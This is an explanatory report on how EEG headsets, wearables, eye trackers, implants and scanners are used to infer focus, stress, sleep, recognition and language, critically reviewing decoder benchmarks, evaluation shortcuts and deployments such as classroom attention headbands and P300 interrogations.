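# AI inference of mental states from brain and body data, and the limits AI systems should respect

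## What do these devices record, and what does it mean to infer a mental state?

Mental-state inference means using data about a person to estimate what they feel, think, know, intend or suffer from. Companies now sell headbands, headphones, watches, rings, wristbands and glasses that record signals from the brain or body, along with software that turns those signals into a score for focus, calm, stress or sleep. The software usually contains a decoder, which is a model trained to map recorded signals to labels, words or images.

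Neural data is information from measuring nervous system activity, though laws differ on whether this includes data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Physiological data consists of bodily measurements such as heart rate, skin conductance, temperature, movement and pupil size. Mental privacy is a person's control over access to their thoughts, emotions and other mental states. Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that specifically protect the brain, its data and the mind.

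### What each sensor measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. The signal from a single nerve cell is far too faint to detect there, so an electrode picks up the summed voltage of a large number of cells active together, weakened and blurred by bone and skin. This voltage is typically measured in microvolts (millionths of a volt), according to the survey *Brain Signal for Secure EEG Biometric Authentication*.

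Analysts can study the rhythms in this trace by using software to split it into frequency bands and calculate the power in each. Rani, Singh and Mishra (2026), in *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap*, use conventional bands: delta (1–4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4–7), alpha (8–13) and beta (13–30). Alpha power rises when people close their eyes, so checking for that rise is a standard basic test of whether a headset works. Researchers also loosely associate alpha with relaxed wakefulness and beta with mental engagement, but no band corresponds to a single mental state.

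Analysts can also look at what follows a particular event. The P300 is a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus that is rare or matters to the person. Rani and colleagues evoked it with the usual "oddball" task. Their 25 volunteers heard 300 tones, 70% low and 30% high, and pressed a key for the high ones. In any single trial, ongoing brain activity largely hides the response. Averaging *n* trials preserves the response and shrinks the unrelated background by a factor of about √*n*, so averaging over the 90 rare tones reduces the background roughly ninefold. A P300 indicates that the brain treated a stimulus as different or relevant, but not why it did so.

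The lights on the back of a watch are used for photoplethysmography. An LED shines into the skin, and a detector next to it measures the light that returns. *Optical Biosensors* explains that arterial blood absorbs light, so the reflection dims with each pulse. Counting the pulses gives heart rate, and timing the gaps between them gives heart-rate variability. A heart that beats every 1,000 milliseconds and a heart that alternates between gaps of 950 and 1,050 milliseconds both beat 60 times a minute. A common index of variability, the root mean square of the differences between successive gaps, is zero for the first heart and 100 milliseconds for the second. A watch times the arrival of blood at the wrist, which comes slightly after the heart's electrical impulse, but the review *Continuous Monitoring of Health and Mobility Indicators in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* reports a high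 correlation between the peaks of the optical and electrical signals.

A skin-conductance sensor applies a small constant voltage between two electrodes and measures the current. When the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, activates the sweat glands, salty fluid fills their ducts and conductance rises. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* separates a baseline that drifts over minutes to hours from brief peaks that come one to five seconds after a stimulus. The measure is sensitive but unspecific, because emotional arousal, mental load, attention and stress all change it. Hard exercise can too, according to *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*. Heat also changes it, often before the wearer notices feeling warm, according to the review *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*.

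Muscle sensors at the wrist use surface electromyography, which records the voltages that muscle fibres produce when motor nerves activate them. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a research wristband from Meta with 48 electrode pins and 16 channels, sampled 2,000 times a second. The paper presents the muscle signal as a way to observe the commands that the central nervous system issues. Meta (2025) stresses in a white paper that the technology "does not sense neural signals from the brain". Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the output is legally neural data depends on the statute.

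An eye tracker films the eye with a camera while small infrared lamps light it. Software calculates the direction of gaze from the offset between the pupil and the lamps' reflection on the cornea, usually after the wearer has looked at a few known points. It also measures the pupil's diameter from the same images. Light has by far the largest effect on the diameter, while mental effort and arousal typically widen it by a fraction of a millimetre.

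### A headband beside a laboratory cap

Research EEG systems typically have 32 to 256 channels. Consumer products have far fewer. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) lists one electrode for the MindWave Mobile 2, five for the Emotiv Insight and 14 for the Emotiv Epoc X. Interaxon's Muse headband has four EEG channels, an optical pulse sensor and an accelerometer, according to the trial protocol *Effect of neurofeedback-assisted mindfulness training on migraine severity*. Laboratory electrodes usually sit in conductive gel, but many consumer electrodes are dry, which raises the electrical resistance where they touch the skin and makes the recording more sensitive to movement.

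Rani and colleagues compared a 64-electrode gel cap with the Neuphony, a cap with eight dry electrodes, by having the same 25 people do the same tasks in both, at least a week apart. Both caps picked up a larger response to rare tones than to common ones. The response was smaller and later in the dry cap, a delay the researchers attributed largely to Bluetooth transmission. They also calculated the ratio of the averaged response to the background fluctuation just before each tone. Averaged across the eight positions, this ratio did not differ significantly between the caps, but it varied widely within the dry cap. At the dry cap's two forehead electrodes it was about −5 decibels, meaning that the response was little more than half the size of the noise, while the gel cap's ratio stayed above zero at every position.

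Many headbands record from the forehead, which is free of hair but close to the muscles of the eyes and brow, which interfere with the recording. This interference is harder to remove with few electrodes. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating brain activity from blinks and muscle noise, can isolate at most as many sources as there are channels.

### One recording, from scalp to claim

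Haruvi, Kopito and colleagues (2022) give enough detail in *Measuring and Modeling the Effect of Audio on Human Focus* to follow a focus score through every step. All of them worked for Arctop, the San Francisco company whose decoding software they used.

Sixty-two people wore a Muse headband at home for four one-hour sessions, each with a different background: silence, a Spotify playlist, an Apple playlist, or a soundscape that the app Endel generated for the listener. They spent half an hour on a task of their choice, such as work, reading or knitting, and then did short calibration tasks (sums, word problems, Tetris). The researchers discarded 11 people's data because of misplaced headbands, misunderstood instructions or internet faults, leaving 51.

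Two filters cleaned the signal. One kept frequencies between 0.5 and 70 hertz, and the other removed 60-hertz interference from the American mains supply. The software then cut the signal into five-second windows, starting a new one every 200 milliseconds. During calibration, it dropped windows with substantial head movement, but during the main task it kept them to avoid gaps in the output.

Each window became 124 numbers, called features. They included the power in seven frequency bands at each electrode, ratios between left and right and between bands, correlations between electrodes, and basic statistics of the waveform. After each task, participants also used a slider running from "Not at all" to "Very" to report how focused they had been. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, learned to predict the slider value (the label) from the features.

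The finished decoder produced five focus values per second. Haruvi and colleagues checked it against the slider reports from the main task and found an average AUC of 0.83. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-focus stretch above a randomly chosen low-focus one. Guessing gives 0.5. They concluded from the decoder's output that personalized soundscapes increased focus compared with silence, and that composers could use such findings to raise or lower listeners' focus with millisecond precision.

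The agreement with self-report is respectable for four dry electrodes in a living room, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Participants rated the main task only twice per session, once for each 15-minute half, so there were 4,500 model outputs for every human report. The study tests whether the decoder's average over 15 minutes tracks a person's later judgement of that period, but it has no labels for testing the second-by-second curve. In the claim about soundscapes, "focus" means the model's estimate of where someone would have put a slider.

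### Where the label comes from

Any decoder of this kind likewise predicts its label, which is at best a stand-in for the mental state. Haruvi and colleagues used self-report as the label. Other researchers assign people a task and name the state after it. In an experiment described in the University of Maryland's *Researchers Can Now Track Listeners' Attention Using Just Earbuds and Echoes*, eight people alternated between focused listening and a demanding game while wearing earbuds that sense tiny vibrations of the ear canal. Listening counted as attention and the game as distraction, so a participant who daydreamed through a listening period would still have been labeled "attentive".

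Neurable (2024), a company that makes EEG headphones, gave people the Stroop task, in which they report the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. A sound then interrupted them, and they had to answer a chatbot, solve a maths problem or recall an object. The company counted these interruptions as distractions, but someone solving a maths problem may be concentrating hard. A decoder that detects these moments is therefore detecting a switch of task, which is related to mind-wandering but distinct from it.

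In medicine, the label is usually an expert's annotation or a diagnosis. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 42 EEG datasets with targets such as sleep stages, seizures and obstructive sleep apnea. The sleep-staging models predict which stage a trained scorer would assign to each 30 seconds of EEG.

Kaifosh and Reardon trained Meta's wristband on gestures that a screen prompted people to make. An observer can see whether a finger touched a thumb, but can't check a label for worry or focus just by looking at the person.

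### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, and it means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Suppose a headset classifies 100 minutes, of which 90 were focused and 10 distracted. A program that always outputs "focused" is right 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Three other measures expose it:

- Sensitivity is the share of distracted minutes that the model flags as distracted, here 0 of 10.
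- Specificity is the share of focused minutes that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 90 of 90.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 50%, which is exactly chance. With more than two classes it is the average success rate per class, and chance is one divided by the number of classes.

Published performance claims are often incomplete. Neurable reports that its algorithm caught 80% of distractions, which is a measure of sensitivity, but the company's post doesn't include the specificity. An algorithm that labeled every minute as distracted would catch 100%. The problem is worse for rare events. Kontras and colleagues warn that a seizure detector can have a high AUC and still produce too many false alarms, so they measure how many seizures a model finds at fixed rates of false alarms per hour.

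A decoder's accuracy also depends on whose data it was trained on. A within-subject test trains and tests a decoder on different recordings from the same person. A cross-subject test uses people whose data was not in the training set, as when a customer first puts on a headset. *A High-Density EEG Dataset for Stimulus-Driven Auditory Attention* (2026) reports a within-subject balanced accuracy of 68% on a listening task, with each person's trials randomly split between training and test. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) reports cross-subject results for 13 models that classified which of five vowels a person was hearing. The models' average accuracies ranged from 19.4% to 21.5%, where chance was 20%. Because the two papers used different tasks, the gap between their results doesn't measure how much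 accuracy changes when a decoder is used on new people.

Kaifosh and Reardon tested how well models that decode muscle signals work on people they weren't trained on. They trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people, and for 98% of them, their own model performed better than every model trained on someone else. Training on large groups, up to several thousand people depending on the task, largely solved the problem. The resulting models recognized gestures and handwriting with over 90% accuracy in people whose data was not used in training.

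Some tests fall in between. Haruvi and colleagues trained their models on other participants, then chose for each person the model that best matched that person's own slider reports during calibration. Their result of 0.83 therefore applies to a headset after its wearer has calibrated it.

### Recording, inferring and acting

A watch that stores a pulse waveform has recorded a measurement of the body. Estimating stress from that waveform is a separate step that requires a model and labels. It can happen years later, on another company's servers, with a model that did not exist when the watch recorded the waveform.

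Evidence that a device records brain activity well does not show that it can infer a mental state. *Real Science, No Mess* (Piper, 2026), on Neurable's website, describes two studies with the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, Neurable's headphones and a gel-based headset recorded brainwaves of similar strength from the same people at the same time, a result that concerns only recording. In the other, the app's "Focus Score" fell when maths problems interrupted a Stroop task, and higher scores went with faster correct answers. This is some evidence that the score can be used to infer task performance. Piper's conclusion that the software "accurately tracks your cognitive state" is considerably broader than either result.

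Acting on the inference is a further step, even when the action is only feedback to the wearer. According to *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment*, the Muse app plays storm and hard rain when it classes the wearer's mind as active, wind and soft rain for neutral, and dripping water and birdsong for calm. Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones* describes an app in development that pauses Spotify when the wearer loses focus. If the decoder is wrong, the listener misses a few seconds of a song. The same error rate would be much more serious if the score went to the listener's employer.

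## What can models decode from EEG, and how far behind the laboratory are consumer headsets?

The evidence that EEG can reveal mental states is strongest for sleep stages, which last for minutes and which trained scorers can label. It is weaker for drowsiness, mental workload and attention, and weaker still for emotion. EEG can detect the brain's response to a familiar item under controlled conditions, but that response is easy to misinterpret. There is no good evidence that a consumer headset can recover the words or images in a wearer's mind, although implants and room-sized scanners can now do some of this.

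### Sleep, drowsiness, workload and emotion

*BrainCodes* (2026) tested sleep staging with electrodes inside the ear, on people whose recordings were not in the training set. Its model reached a balanced accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 41.8% for the best competing model. Scorers normally distinguish five stages, so guessing would give 20%. The ear signal clearly contains information about sleep, but averaged across stages, the model still mislabeled nearly half of the segments. A nightly total for deep sleep can still be accurate if these errors happen to cancel out.

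Drowsiness also changes slowly, and a camera can check it. SEED-VIG, a widely used dataset, pairs EEG from people in a driving simulator with the share of time their eyes were closed. A camera facing the driver can measure this directly, whereas a headset can only estimate it. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models predict this measure for drivers outside the training data. CBraMod had the largest error of all the methods, though it came first on an emotion dataset in the same comparison, so success with one mental state is evidently a poor guide to success with another.

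For mental workload, researchers usually compare a demanding task, such as subtraction, with rest or an easier task. A decoder can then use any difference between the two conditions, including eye movements and muscle tension. Results from consumer hardware are scarce. *BrainCodes*, which appeared only in October 2026, describes its tests as the first benchmark of large pretrained EEG models on consumer wearables. On a mental-state task recorded with the four-channel Muse headband, it could not separate the leading models, because each model's results varied more than the models differed from one another. On a task in which wearers imagined making movements, *BrainCodes* reached 58.9% and the best alternative 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

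Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEEG-Bench*, ran a much larger comparison of ten pretrained models on 54 datasets, mostly training and testing on different people. Most models did better than chance on most tasks. The hardest tasks included identifying which of two speakers a listener was attending to, distinguishing normal from reversed speech, and determining whether a picture showed something biological. Identifying the attended speaker is the closest of these to everyday "attention".

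Arousal, or how worked up a person feels, was also among the hardest targets. To build emotion datasets, researchers typically show people film clips or play them music, then label the EEG with the emotion the clip was meant to produce or the one the viewer reported. If all the "sad" recordings come from the same few clips, a decoder may learn to recognize the brain's response to those images and sounds rather than to sadness. It would then score well in the laboratory but fail on someone who is sad about something else.

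### Do larger models help?

The pretrained models in these comparisons are known as EEG foundation models. Each one trains on a large pool of unlabeled recordings and then adapts to a particular task. Most learn by filling in gaps, a method called masked reconstruction:

1. Software filters recordings from many datasets, brings them to a common sampling rate and cuts each channel into short patches.
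2. It hides some of the patches, usually at random.
3. A neural network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the predictions closer to the real signal.

The quantity to minimize is typically the average squared error over the hidden patches,

L = (1/|Ω|) Σ ‖x̂ₚ − xₚ‖²,

where Ω is the set of hidden patches, xₚ is the real signal in patch p and x̂ₚ is the prediction. Some models reconstruct the frequency content of the patch, or a compressed code for it, instead of the waveform.

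Because this step needs no labels, it can use far more data than an expert could annotate. Among the 55 models that Liu and colleagues surveyed, LaBraM used 2,500 hours of EEG and REVE used more than 61,000. But much of an EEG trace is noise, and Liu and colleagues warn that a network can use its capacity to reproduce artifacts and quirks of a recording that don't help with the eventual task.

After pretraining, researchers add a classifier and train it on labeled examples. They can freeze the pretrained network and train only the classifier, which tests whether the network has already learned something general, or they can retrain everything. Nine of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested did significantly better with full retraining. Their comparison also included small networks trained from scratch. The table shows the best result of each type on four two-way tasks, where chance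 is 50%. The columns for new people show models trained on other participants, and the columns for calibration show models that had only a small amount of labeled data from the person they were tested on.

| Task (balanced accuracy, %) | Small model, new people | Foundation model, new people | Small model, calibration | Foundation model, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, dataset A | 78.5 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
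| P300, dataset B | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 61.6 |
| Seizure or the minutes before it | 80.2 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Normal or abnormal clinical recording | 81.5 | 81.9 | not tested | not tested |

The foundation models scored highest only on abnormal clinical recordings, by less than half a point, and the top model's pretraining data included that dataset. The calibration results are more surprising, because pretraining is mainly supposed to help models learn from a few examples.

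Foundation models do better on other benchmarks. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) reports average scores on new people of 64.6% and 62.7% for two of them, against 58.1% for the best conventional model. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, seven of ten foundation models beat EEGConformer, a conventional network, after full retraining, but only five did with the pretrained part frozen. In *NeuralBench* (2026), which covers 36 tasks, foundation models ranked highest, but a network with 150,000 parameters compared well with one with 69 million. Results evidently depend on the choice of tasks and on how carefully each team tuned the small models. Together, the benchmarks suggest that pretraining adds a few percentage points on some tasks, but they don't suggest that it lets models decode a new kind of mental state.

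It also does little to make up for missing electrodes. When Lu and colleagues blanked out 60% or 80% of channels at random, most models dropped to near chance on most tasks. A four-electrode headband has over 90% fewer channels than a 64-electrode cap. The comparison somewhat understates what the headband can do, because a model can adapt to those four electrodes by training on them, as *BrainCodes* did.

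### Headbands in classrooms and offices

Companies deployed attention headsets well before these benchmarks existed. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), a Chinese-language essay on the market for brain data, describes the Focus headband, which BrainCo supplied to primary schools in China. The headband sent each child's attention data to BrainCo's servers. Teachers could see the data, but the children and their parents could not. The programme stopped soon after The Wall Street Journal published a video about it.

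The headset maker Emotiv has been testing a system for offices that uses a headset and earbuds. It tracks employees' attention and stress through the working day and suggests a break when stress stays high and attention falls. Emotiv originally intended to anonymize the data or show it only to the employee. Its chief executive, Tan Le, predicted that brain tracking at work would be fairly common within five years. According to Huxiu, truck drivers and miners already wear EEG headbands that warn of fatigue. The maker of the BrainBit headband advertises it for lengthening schoolchildren's attention spans and for choosing matches on dating apps.

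The essay gives no accuracy figures for any of these products. The best available evidence for a comparable device is still the home study of focus by Haruvi and colleagues, which tested 15-minute averages in cooperative adults after calibration. A teacher looking at a live dashboard instead wants to know whether a particular child, who may be fidgeting, is following the lesson right now. Testing that would require an independent measure of attention or learning, collected minute by minute from children whose data the developers had not used. The evidence for even the better-studied home device is therefore too weak to support the claim made for the classroom product.

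Fatigue warnings are easier to justify. Drowsiness has observable signs, the wearer has good reason to want the alarm, and an unnecessary alarm may lead only to a short break. But dangerous drowsiness is rare in most shifts, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### Recognizing a familiar item

Examiners can use the P300 to test whether a person recognizes what they are looking at. In a typical test, they show one item that matters only to someone with particular knowledge, such as the weapon used in a crime, among several similar but irrelevant items. Each item appears many times, and software averages the responses to it. Someone who recognizes the critical item should show a larger P300 to it than to the others, while someone without the knowledge should respond to all of the items in roughly the same way.

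In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues tested this idea with an inexpensive Emotiv gaming headset. They recorded volunteers' EEG while showing them images related to private facts, such as banks, faces and places. The responses reduced the uncertainty about the correct answer by roughly 15 to 40% compared with random guessing. This made the private facts easier to guess but did not reveal them outright. The result became a standard warning about giving apps access to raw EEG.

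Studies with laboratory caps have repeatedly found that such tests detect knowledge better than chance in cooperative volunteers. But Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2004 that people can defeat the tests by secretly giving the irrelevant items a meaning, for example by wiggling a toe whenever a certain one appears. Those items then also produce a P300, so they differ less from the items the person recognizes. The P300 accuracies in the table above, about 62% to 79%, come from people who instead concentrated on the target because they wanted the computer to find it.

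According to Huxiu, police in Dubai have nevertheless used the method for several years, with a system called iCognative that records suspects' EEG while they look at objects or information connected with a crime. In one case, officers reportedly showed a murder suspect the weapon, saw a spike in his EEG and presented him with the result, after which he confessed. The confession can't validate the test, because a suspect who believes that a machine has exposed him may confess however accurate the machine is, and some innocent people confess under pressure. A P300 also doesn't show why an item is familiar. A witness, or someone who saw the weapon in a news report, could produce the same response as the killer.

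### Words from inside the skull

Language decoding shows the gap between laboratory and consumer equipment most clearly, because researchers have tried it with every kind of sensor. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The rate can exceed 100% if the decoder adds enough extra words. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters.

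Implants give the best results. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. All four had lost most or all of their ability to speak. Three of them silently imagined saying sentences while a decoder produced text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. For the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

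Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce and were not trying to communicate. They had one participant memorize a sequence of three arrows and then reproduce it with a joystick, expecting that she would silently repeat something like "up, right, up". While she waited to move, a decoder could distinguish the arrows at each position above chance. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when the sequence appeared as a line drawing, which suggests that the signal came from silent words and not from planning the hand movement. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes without being told how, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial.

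When participants thought freely about a favourite film quotation, the decoder's output was largely gibberish, though it produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds. So an implant can pick up fragments of private speech when researchers know roughly what to expect, but it can't yet transcribe a train of thought. A decoder trained only on attempts to speak aloud also responded to inner speech above chance. The team tested countermeasures, including a keyword that the user thinks to unlock the system.

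Results vary greatly between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes two participants with implants in a different brain area who silently spoke one of eight words. Real-time decoding accuracy was 79% for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Implants that decode attempted movement are closer to practical use. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard, using as few as 30 sentences for calibration. Two people with paralysis typed at up to 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

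### Stories and typing from large scanners

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds, which is too slow to separate individual words in normal speech. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin worked around this with a decoder that, Physics World reported, could reconstruct continuous language over extended periods. A language model generated possible word sequences, a second model predicted the brain response each would cause, and the system kept the sequences whose predictions best matched the scan. Participants first spent 16 hours listening to podcasts in the scanner. For a new story, the output usually captured some of the gist in different words.

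The decoder needed the participant's cooperation. Its performance fell sharply when listeners silently named animals or told themselves a different story, and a decoder trained on one person worked barely above chance on another. Tang and Huth later cut the training time for a new person to about an hour by aligning that person's brain responses with those of earlier participants, partly using silent films. This weakens the protection that long training sessions offered, though a person still has to lie still in a scanner and pay attention. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* describes another fMRI method, which writes captions for scenes that people are watching or picturing.

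Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. It is as fast as EEG, and the skull distorts magnetic fields much less than voltages. Meta's Brain2Qwerty project used both methods on the same task, so it is the most useful single comparison here. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes how skilled typists read a short Spanish sentence, waited and then typed it from memory, without seeing the letters appear. Twenty people wore a 64-sensor EEG cap and 19 provided usable MEG recordings from a 306-sensor scanner, with a few people in both groups. The model analysed half a second of brain activity around each keystroke, combined information across the sentence, and used a language model to correct the result.

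*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), the preprint version of the study, reports an average character error rate of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG from a full laboratory cap. The published version reports a lower MEG average of 29%, with 18% for the best participant.

A second version in June 2026 used only MEG. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%, and errors kept falling as the data grew. The best participant's rate was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from facial muscles, notes that the network that reads the brain signals had a 55% error rate by itself and that language models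 lowered it by 16 points.

These numbers overlap with those for decoding inner speech from implants, but the tasks are very different. Brain2Qwerty's participants were moving their fingers, and the first version's errors suggested that it relied heavily on the brain's movement signals. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets out a contest in decoding heard words, says there is no clear path from this approach to patients who can't move their fingers. Sources also disagree about the system's speed. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes it as capable of real-time decoding, while The Next Web (2026) reports that it produces nothing until a typing session has ended.

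Decoding speech that people only hear is harder. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, cites a character error rate of 65.8% for MEG with ten hours of recordings per person. Some of the apparent progress was also illusory. An influential method from *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) takes a three-second segment of MEG from the start of each word and processes all the segments in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring segments overlap. A network can line up the shared parts to infer how long each word lasted, which is a good clue to the word.

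In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tested this by replacing the brain recording with an artificial signal that contained no brain activity but kept the overlap. The task was to choose among the 50 most frequent words, so uniform guessing would score 2%. The method scored 22.3% on real MEG and 22.0% on the artificial signal. When the network had to decode each word separately, its score on real MEG fell to 9.5%.

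Decoding words separately worked better for whole sentences. With five recordings of every word and help from a language model, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached a word error rate of 36.6%, compared with 65.6% from one recording. They tested one participant with about 80 hours of data, using a vocabulary of 92 words and known starting times for every word. In November 2026, *Technical Report on RUNE*, by Yang and Duan, described a system that placed the correct word among its top ten candidates 64% of the time, 17 points better than an earlier system.

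### Words from the scalp

Several earlier papers had reported translating EEG directly into text, with scores that seemed to rival those of implants. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that these scores were almost no evidence of EEG decoding. The models wrote one word at a time, and during testing the software supplied the correct previous words before each prediction. This technique, called teacher forcing, is normal in training, but in a test it provides most of the answer. A language model given "It's not a particularly" has a reasonable chance of continuing well without any brain data.

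To measure the effect, Jo and colleagues trained and tested the same models on random numbers. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which measures how many of its words also occur in the correct text. With teacher forcing, a model based on the language model BART scored 39.3 on EEG and 39.7 on random numbers. Without teacher forcing, it scored 13.7 and 14.2, and the models often began with "He was" regardless of what the person had been reading. For example, the output for a lukewarm film review was a sentence about a man winning a seat in Congress.

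Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the test with eight models and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise on the standard reading dataset. They then collected better data over eight days from participants wearing a 128-channel cap, who read sentences and silently recalled them word by word, repeating each sentence many times. The models had to produce a numerical representation of each sentence's meaning rather than text. These representations correlated with the correct ones at 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

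So EEG seems to contain very little information about silently recalled language. Each model worked for only one person, and because the sentences recurred across sessions, the models may have been matching recordings to familiar sentences. The same data show why progress is difficult. Recordings from the same person were more alike on the same day than on different days, and recordings from different people were the least alike. Among recordings from one person on one day, those of the same sentence were only slightly more alike than those of different sentences.

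Consumer headsets are at a disadvantage to laboratory caps because they have fewer electrodes, which are often dry and sit in a slightly different place each time the wearer puts the headset on. Even Huxiu's essay, which warns about where the technology is going, says that wearable EEG can't yet decode thoughts as the Texas scanner and the Californian implants have. Matching a laboratory cap wouldn't be enough to decode language reliably, because decoding from the cap gives results only just distinguishable from noise when people silently recall sentences, and gets most characters wrong when they type.

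## What does eye tracking reveal about a person?

Eye tracking can identify a person and reveal what they type. It can also detect mental effort, but a change in light can easily look like a change in effort. The evidence that it reveals personality is weak. Regulators have cleared a few medical tests that use eye tracking, each for a narrow purpose.

Several headsets contain eye trackers, including the Apple Vision Pro, the Meta Quest Pro and the PlayStation VR2. Most smart glasses don't yet. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have no eye tracker, but its Orion prototype and Aria Gen 2 research glasses do (Heo, Lee and Kim, 2026, *GAZEleak*). Software can also estimate gaze from ordinary webcam video, though changes in lighting and head position make the estimate less accurate.

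### From eye movements to attention and effort

An eye tracker measures where the eyes are pointing, often 60 to 250 times a second. Software divides these readings into fixations, when the eyes stay roughly still, and saccades, when they jump to a new point, usually in 30 to 80 milliseconds. The tracker also records blinks and pupil diameter.

Fixations give information about attention because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze and must look directly at whatever they want to examine. A longer fixation often means they are processing it more deeply. The sequence of saccades shows how someone searches a scene or works through a page. Blinks tend to get longer as people become sleepy. The pupil widens with arousal and effort because brain regions that raise alertness also act on the muscles of the iris.

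People can also attend to something without looking at it. In an experiment described in *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018), people looked at the centre of a screen that was bright on one side and dark on the other, and shifted their attention to one side without moving their eyes. Their pupils were slightly smaller when they attended to the bright side. Researchers can use this effect to tell, with around 90% accuracy on a single trial, whether someone is attending to something bright or dark. This requires a specially designed display, but an app could show one to its users because it controls what they see.

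### Why light confuses the measurement

The pupil ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres in diameter. According to Mathôt, it starts to shrink about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, and also shrinks when people focus on something close.

Yilmaz, Karadeniz and colleagues (2026) measured how light and mental effort each affect pupil size in the same headset (*Disentangling Cognitive Load From Visual Reflexes*). They first switched the whole view between dark and bright grey for 22 volunteers, which changed the average pupil diameter by 1.52 mm. They then kept the view at a constant grey while the volunteers listened to spoken digits. The volunteers silently repeated each digit in the easy blocks and added it to the one before in the hard blocks. Pupils were on average 0.38 mm wider in the hard blocks, a quarter of the effect of light. This difference ranged from 0.07 to 1.18 mm across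 volunteers.

Pupils shrank about five times faster in response to light than they widened during the arithmetic. This is weaker evidence that the experiment isolated mental effort than Yilmaz and colleagues suggest, because they smoothed the arithmetic recordings much more heavily, which lowers the peak speed, and because pupils widen more slowly than they shrink even when light is the only cause. The constant brightness during the task is better evidence. The experiment still can't separate effort from general arousal, as they acknowledge. Someone who found the arithmetic stressful could have shown the same widening.

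Brightness changes constantly in a film, a game or a walk down the street. One remedy is to predict the pupil's response to light and subtract it. *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients With Alcohol Dependence* used software that does this based on the brightness of the images in the headset. Smart glasses would have to measure the light around the wearer instead. Subtraction may not be enough, because *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* found evidence that the light level changes the size of the pupil's response to effortful listening. Small differences in lighting may matter less, since *Beyond visual comfort* found no significant difference in pupil measures between office lighting at 300 and 500 lux.

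Caffeine, alcohol and lack of sleep also affect the pupil, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. The pupil also shrinks with age, by an average of 0.3 mm per decade according to *Understanding the effects of mild traumatic brain injury*, nearly as large as the effect of the arithmetic. A pupil measurement is therefore weak evidence of effort unless the software can compare it with a baseline from the same person in similar light.

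### Interests and reading ability

Where someone looks shows fairly reliably what has caught their attention, but reveals little about why. People may stare at a face because they like it, dislike it, recognize it or find it confusing. Pupil size doesn't reveal the reason either. *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* describes studies in which people's pupils were larger when smells were stronger. The smells included rose, lemon and rotten eggs, so a large pupil could accompany either pleasure or disgust.

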